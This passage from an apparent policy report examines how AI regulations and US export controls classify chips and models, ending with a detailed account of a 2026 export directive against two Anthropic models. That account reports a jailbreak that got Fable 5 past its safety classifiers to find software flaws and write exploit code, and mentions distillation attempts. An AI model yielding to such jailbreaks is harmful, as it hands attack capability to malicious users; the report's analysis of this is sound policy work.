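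### Updating a definition

Finally, officials need a way to change the measure, though an authority with the power to update a threshold quickly may not use it. By July 2025, France and Germany had been pressing the European Commission to use its power to raise the EU's compute threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed itself the following April, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Raising the threshold would release some developers from their duties, so the decision is political as well as technical.

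A US federal agency that wants to change a definition in its regulations normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects estimates of six months to more than four years for this process. The average was 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation, though small changes to a definition might take less time. If the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, it would be about ten times larger after 1.5 years and about 200 times larger after 3.5.

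An agency can move faster by skipping the comment process for "good cause", for example in a national security emergency. One agency relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the market and the weather a month ahead. An AI regulator might argue that it can't predict model capabilities either, but it would be safer if Congress gave it a faster procedure. Congress can let an agency issue a rule before taking comments, or tell it how often to update a definition.

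A federal regulation can adopt an outside technical standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, but the agency must specify the version, and the regulation cannot automatically follow later ones. An agency therefore cannot avoid repeated rulemaking by referring to a standard that experts keep up to date. If a regulation classified models by their score on version 1 of a cyber test, and models began scoring near the maximum, a harder version 2 would have no legal effect until the agency amended its rule.

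Congress has more freedom. The statutory definition of "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines, including its future editions. For toys, Congress effectively made an industry body's safety standard law and required the regulator to incorporate later revisions. It could do the same with an AI test, though whoever maintained the test would then help decide which companies the law covered.

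### Compute first, evaluation second

A common compromise is to use compute to decide which models deserve attention, and to use evaluations to decide what to do about them. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one group that supports well-designed compute thresholds, another that rejects them as poor proxies for risk, and a third that would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. Ansari's view is close to that of the third group. He argues that a compute threshold is useful for a first screening but can't regulate what happens after training.

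The EU's presumption is a version of this arrangement. A provider can try to rebut it with evidence about its model's capabilities. But in California, a developer can't leave the frontier category by showing that its model is weak. Evaluations matter only after a developer is in the category, under the developer's own framework.

When the two measures are combined, compute gives a developer early notice and spares small developers the cost of extensive testing. The later evaluation can then examine the finished model together with its tools. It can also correct the first kind of error by showing that a model with a large training run isn't especially capable.

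The second stage cannot correct the opposite error, because a model below the compute threshold never reaches it. The distilled model described earlier, at 5 × 10^24 operations, would not trigger an evaluation even if it could find and exploit software flaws as well as its parent can. Lowering the threshold would catch more such models but require many more evaluations. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but somebody has to notice what the model can do first.

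The second stage also needs staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, a unit of that size would have between three and nine models per person. Providers do most of the testing, so the unit need not examine every model, but it would have to rely heavily on their results.

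*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a different use of evaluations, in which regulators compare test results with training compute and regularly adjust the compute threshold, with advice from a panel of experts. The legal test would stay simple and would be more likely to keep matching actual capability. It would still miss an unusually efficient model, and under US federal law each adjustment could require a new rule unless Congress had provided a quicker way.

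## How do export controls classify chips and models?

The United States restricts exports of AI technology by listing items according to their technical characteristics and by requiring licences for certain end uses. Both methods are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations. Most of its AI controls apply to chips, which are easier to measure than models. It has listed model weights only once, using training compute as the test, and never enforced that entry.

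### Lists and end uses

Every entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit stands for the broad field, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter stands for the kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. An exporter finds the entry that fits its product, regardless of the buyer's purpose, and then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination.

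An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, or on who the buyer is. It can apply to products that need no licence under their list entry. It usually applies only if the exporter has "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. BIS can also notify a single company, through an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. BIS has used such letters for chips, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive requiring a licence for two named models, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

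### The geospatial software rule of 2020

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on controlling a long list of "emerging technologies". The AI part included neural networks, computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing, which together covered most of the field. The first AI control to follow, in January 2020, covered only software for training a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. BIS classified this software under the number 0D521.

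To fall within the entry, software had to be "specially designed" for that purpose and do four things. It had to:

- give users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, on the examples
- use the trained network to find similar objects in other images.

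Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS put the software in a series of temporary entries, which expire after a year unless extended, and later extended this entry.

The definition specifies both an application and a method. A program that found missile launchers just as well but had no graphical interface would not meet it. A general-purpose model that could pick out vehicles in a satellite photograph uploaded by a user would not meet it either, because nobody specially designed it for that task. The narrow definition made it fairly clear to exporters whether they were covered, but newer technology could easily fall outside it.

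### How to score a chip

BIS took a broader approach in October 2022, when it listed advanced chips under ECCN 3A090. The current test comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips can generally do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives similar scores for both. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it can do about 1,979 trillion, for a score of 15,832. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in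 the data, but exporters must ignore those speeds when calculating the score.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Without this measure, a manufacturer could replace one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP threshold. For instance, a chip with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 7.7 and falls into the stricter category despite its modest TPP.

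| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These thresholds date from 2023. The November 2026 rule changed which exports need a licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new TPP or density thresholds among the changes. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is outside both categories if its TPP is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming hardware.

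The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would apply to a chip with that score. The H20 was therefore outside both categories, and Nvidia could initially sell it to China without a licence under 3A090.

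### Designing chips below the thresholds

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design around the controls. The 2022 version of the entry covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. Nvidia then sold the A800 in China, which had the same processing speed but a data rate of 400. It made the same kind of change to the H100 to produce the H800. BIS responded in 2023 by dropping the data rate test and adding performance density, which brought both chips under the controls.

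Nvidia also adapted its gaming cards. The RTX 4090's total processing performance (TPP) was over the 4,800 threshold, so the company produced the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Legally, none of this was evasion, because published thresholds define exactly what companies may sell. But it shows the weakness of controls based on a few specifications. The H20 calculated slowly but had faster memory than the standard H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is generating answers, but TPP doesn't measure it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its data rate or a combination of the two. The published thresholds stayed the same. A few months later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences.

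BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) had already added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor, to the list under 3A090.c. The threshold is again a density, and the entry covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

A factory that makes chips designed by someone else may not know the finished product's score, and the customer may lie about it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore presumed that advanced logic chips belonged in 3A090.a and were for data centres. One way to rebut the presumption was for an eligible manufacturer or packaging company to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count was thus a proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy for a chip's usefulness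 in AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

Thresholds also affect how officials judge licence applications. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming against sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and now reviews them case by case, subject to conditions. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, qualifies, but the newer B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high. The H200 remains in the stricter category, so a chip's classification alone doesn't determine whether China can get it.

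### Model weights under ECCN 4E091

BIS extended the list from chips to models in the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also added ECCN 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 had used the same figure, but it required companies to report such models to the government, whereas 4E091 would have required a licence to send the weights abroad.

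The entry's main exemptions were for models whose weights were already published and for closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The second exemption would have narrowed the category as open models improved, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when foreign buyers can download a better one. The EU AI Act also uses a relative test, but it compares a model with the most advanced models, open or closed.

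Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories would have had a broad exception from the licence requirement. The controls also covered some weights produced abroad with advanced US chips, so a developer couldn't avoid them just by training its model in another country.

BIS justified the control by the harm that advanced models might do in the wrong hands, including aiding military and intelligence work, making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and supporting human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The 2023 order had also included the weapons and cyberattack risks. But an exporter would not have had to test for any of these dangers, because the entry depended on the operation count and on how the weights were released.

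BIS excluded open models from the entry because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publication currently outweighed the risks. Oddly, the example company, whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, might have needed a licence to send private weights to a single foreign customer, but the entry no longer applied once the company had put the weights online for everyone.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those objections were mainly to the chip licensing system and are not evidence that 10^26 was the wrong threshold for weights.

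The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during this time whether some parts of the rule that codified earlier BIS guidance were still valid. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091, so the US list no longer has an entry for AI model weights. An end-use control or a letter from BIS could still require a company to get a licence before sending closed weights to a particular buyer.

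### Why published weights escape control

The 4E091 exemption followed the general principle that unclassified software and technology are mostly not subject to the EAR once they are "published". Material counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. So the example company needs no licence to put its weights online, and neither does a downloader in Texas who sends a copy to Beijing. The weights would not count as published if the company gave them only to selected customers who had promised not to pass them on.

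The principle protects scientific publication and open-source software. It also reflects a practical limit, because a licence requirement can't stop the spread of something anyone can already copy. Khawam makes this point about open-weight models, saying that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Officials would therefore have to act before publication, when they might not yet know what the model can do.

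End-use controls leave most of this gap open because they generally apply only to items subject to the EAR. The government could narrow the principle, as it already has for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce parts of a gun. A similar exception for powerful model weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, and it would not cover models that developers in other countries had trained and released without controlled US technology.

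Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possibility, because people need hardware to run a large model or train it further, even if the weights are free.

### Remote access to chips

For years, foreign companies could use US chips without importing them. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. For example, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*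 (Morales, 2026) reports that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used chips in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

BIS had begun to address this in May 2025. On the day it announced that it was withdrawing the Diffusion Rule, it warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips if they knew that a buyer would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under that warning, the need for a licence depended on the model's purpose, whereas under the November 2026 rule it depends mostly on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets.

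Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, in one data centre or several linked ones. About 760 H100 chips would exceed that (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758), as would 334 of the faster B200s. Two linked sites that each gave Chinese customers access to 400 H100s would also exceed the threshold. The 2,000 B200s in Norway total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

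This is a low threshold for training a leading model. If 758 H100s ran at half their peak speed on 16-bit calculations, they would take about ten months to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than eight years to reach 10^26. The example company would have used about 52,000 such chips for its 90-day training run. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, though they could run or fine-tune existing ones. The low figure is consistent with BIS's stated aim, which covers both training and running advanced models.

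The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than treating every remote login as an export. The condition still applies after delivery, so a data centre that starts with European customers and later rents a significant volume of computing to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

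A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted from those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

### The dangers and the exemption

BIS says advanced models trained or run on this hardware could, for example, help develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons, and support cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". Weapons of mass destruction and cyber operations also appeared in the justification for 4E091. Algorithmic theft is a less common concern in the laws and company frameworks discussed so far.

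The origin of this list is hard to trace. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Neither the press release nor the rule's opening explanation cites a company's safety framework. The overlap could come from the 2023 order, the Diffusion Rule or a shared view of what AI might make more dangerous.

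The dangers are reasons for the rule, but a model doesn't have to pose them for the rule to apply. A data centre doesn't have to find out whether its Chinese customer's model can design a weapon, and the 12,000,000 limit applies to the customer even if the model is harmless.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat. If ByteDance used the Norwegian chips only to choose videos for TikTok, the exemption might apply, but it would not if ByteDance used them to train a general-purpose language model, even with the same owner and amount of computing. A data centre that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running, which it cannot learn from the hardware specifications.

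The remote access rule uses most of the bases for classification described earlier. It covers chips based on their technical characteristics and customers based on where they are headquartered. Total TPP is a proxy for what the customer could do with the chips, and the exemption depends on use. Although capability is the reason for the rule, no part of it measures what a model can do.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

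The November rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models". A footnote explains that "Super Intelligence" and "SI" replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" under Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also describes the order as replacing one term with the other.

According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), SI in the order includes AI as existing statute defines it: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The new wording therefore doesn't limit the controls to systems that far exceed human abilities, which is what "superintelligence" usually means in AI research. The simple CV screener in the earlier example is "Super Intelligence" in the order's sense, and so is a shop's recommender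 system, even though the export rule exempts the recommender.

The order applies to official communications, reports and other non-statutory documents from then on, and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* also concludes that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now. Under the November rule, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's ECCN, the TPP total, where the customer is headquartered and what the exporter knows. Replacing "SI" with "AI" throughout the rule would not change the result of any of these tests.

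The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The deadline was 28 November. The draft is to be proposed legislation, so Congress would still have to pass it before the definition became law. If Congress adopted a narrower definition based on high capability, laws that currently cover all AI might cover much less. Wiley adds that the order may have other effects if federal terms begin to differ from those used in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes, which refer to AI.

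### European and British lists

The EU and the United Kingdom also combine lists of items with end-use controls. Their lists largely follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries agree on common controls for dual-use technology. The traditional Wassenaar entry for computers counts operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits scientific simulation. The US formula also counts operations on shorter numbers, which make up most AI computation.

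In 2025, the EU added some advanced computing chips, as well as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, to its control list. The UK had added quantum and semiconductor technology in 2024. Neither revision created an entry for AI model weights or set a training-compute threshold, so the EU uses its 10^25 figure to regulate the providers of models on its market but not to license exports of those models.

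Both lists exempt software and technology in the public domain, much as the US rules exempt published material. The EU also has an end-use control with no close counterpart in the US chip rules. An exporter may need authorisation for unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the buyer might use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An AI system specially designed to monitor people covertly could fall under that control even if it took little computing to train.

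## What happened when two named models were put under export control?

In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Officials were worried about the models' hacking ability, but the department never stated how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence.

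### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen conversations for misuse. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model usually answered instead. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

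Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials learned of the report and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides give different accounts of what followed. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark reprinted by IAPP, that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and imposed the controls only as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

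The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to send either model to any destination, or to release it to any "foreign person", including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence getting hold of the models, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specific details.

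Two more letters followed, on 26 and 30 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the first, and the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the second.

| Letter | Licence requirement | Diversion risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Both models, for every foreign person | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern | No specific fault identified |
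| 26 June | Lifted for Mythos 5 only, for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | Commerce had evaluated it | Lutnick judged them appropriate |
| 30 June | Withdrawn for both models | BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" | Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, work on standards for releases and report malicious activity |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government had approved each organisation that would use it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, Spencer Fane notes. In September he said the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

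### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

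Anthropic's evidence is specific, since the company named the models and others could try to repeat the test, but it had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the first letter.

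### The legal argument

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, so the licence requirement took effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. To apply such a letter to Fable 5, the department needed a legal ground for the restriction, an item that export law covers, and a transaction that counts as an export.

Lutnick cited two provisions as legal grounds. One of them, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach "military-intelligence" users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this fear a factual basis. But the provision concerns particular countries and users, while the letter's licence requirement covered every foreign person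 in the world, including, for example, a Canadian engineer at a bank. Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented.

The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a worldwide rule better because it isn't limited to military intelligence. According to an export control expert in the Reuters report, the department had never used this power before.

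Treating a whole model as the controlled item was also new. The entry for model weights that BIS added in 2025, and never enforced, covered only the weights. Lutnick did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Mythos 5, although the EAR's definition of "technology" depends on such a link.

The main dispute is over whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, sets out the case that a prompt and its answer are not a release. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS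 took a similar view in earlier advice on cloud computing, which covered software that people use over a network without receiving its source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, though Congress may also legislate to confirm a power an agency already has.

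The government's best reply is that models can be distilled. Somebody abroad could send a model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Some of the model's ability would then end up abroad, even though its weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic itself had reported large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to distil its models, and one of Fable 5's classifiers was meant to stop them.

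The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programs exist as source code, which people can read, and object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release. The comparison is strongest for foreign nationals in the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only them. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop one person from asking one question.

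Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack may be information needed to use items the EAR already controls. The user clearly receives that answer, so there is no need to argue about release. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular kinds of answer. The theory therefore justifies the letter only if Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users, which was disputed.

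The government's legal case is strongest for controlling access to the weights. Rozenshtein considers them the "actual technology item", so giving a foreign employee at Anthropic direct access to them is probably a release. Yet the letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's commentary, explains that export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this reading, if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyberattack capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This practical argument supports a short emergency order, but it doesn't answer the objection that the law may not cover access at all.

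BIS could have taken a more conventional route. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry on the control list, in the series BIS used for geospatial software in 2020, with technical parameters that every developer could check. Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services for Russia, but it also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In November 2026, BIS restricted remote use of advanced chips by attaching conditions to the exported hardware, so that rule does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

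### Questions in Congress and a lawsuit

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated them all against one standard. Other questions were whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

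Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said that officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. His answer covered is-informed letters in general, but not the separate process for emerging technologies that the four members had asked about.

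Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had led to the decision, and said officials had weighed the dangers of letting the model spread. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that builds litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argues that the directive exceeds the 2018 act and that a model's answers are informational materials. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick has kept the power to reimpose them. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or dismissal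 as of early December 2026, so whether access is an export remains open.

### A control without a capability threshold

Anthropic itself described the models in terms of their capabilities. In its launch announcement, it called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity and wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", including a "substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". It said the models could find and exploit software flaws, carry out several stages of an attack, and do a difficult step in designing viruses for gene therapy, a skill that could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

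The published passages of Lutnick's letters name the models and mention the danger of diversion, but they repeat none of Anthropic's description of the models' abilities. There is therefore no documented evidence that officials borrowed Anthropic's wording, although they clearly knew about those abilities.

This was not capability-based classification either. The underlying model was as capable on 30 June, when the licence requirement ended, as it had been on 12 June, but Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic's promises and the government's assessment of the risk had changed. The letter also did not cover the older Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" that model in most cases. The example company, whose model also finds and exploits software flaws, could not have learned from the letter whether it needed a licence.

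A threshold would have forced officials to choose a baseline, as companies do in their safety frameworks. A commentator in Tech Policy Press asks whether the government is regulating "net-new capabilities" or capabilities regardless of whether other models already have them. Anthropic assumed the former in its defence, because restricting Fable 5 denies an attacker very little if other models can find the same flaws. If a capability counts even when other models share it, nearly every frontier model could come under control.

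Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could reproduce its results. Officials could use the scale to decide when to worry about Fable 5, but not to decide which models need safeguards, because it measures failures of safeguards.

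### Does describing a model as dangerous invite control?

Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had suffered for its candour. An online essay, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, suggests that the company's warnings made the public see its models as dangerous, which may have led to the export controls. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect jailbreaks, and Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* argues that this made it easier to scrutinise than more secretive competitors. The article argues that if governments restrict the companies that disclose most, other developers will learn to disclose less.

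Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos may have contributed to the export controls, and the timing fits. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale, although it had similar scores in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The essay on macrostrategic implications reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71% on expert cyber tasks and Mythos 69%, a difference within the margin of error.

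But there are other explanations. The immediate trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, not anything Anthropic had published. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at first, at the government's request. Anthropic's warnings may still have mattered indirectly. It had held back Mythos Preview from general release as too dangerous, so a way around the safeguards on a similar model looked serious by the company's own standard.

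Developers did not obviously start understating their models' capabilities after the episode. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model". Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* now describes the latest version as its most capable for cybersecurity research. OpenAI publicly classified Astra as Critical for cyber capability that September. These examples are evidence against a strong chilling effect but not against a weak one, because strong claims attract customers as well as regulators, and outsiders can't see what the companies left out.

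Kessler testified that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the June executive order. A developer might therefore tell the government more in private while telling the public less.

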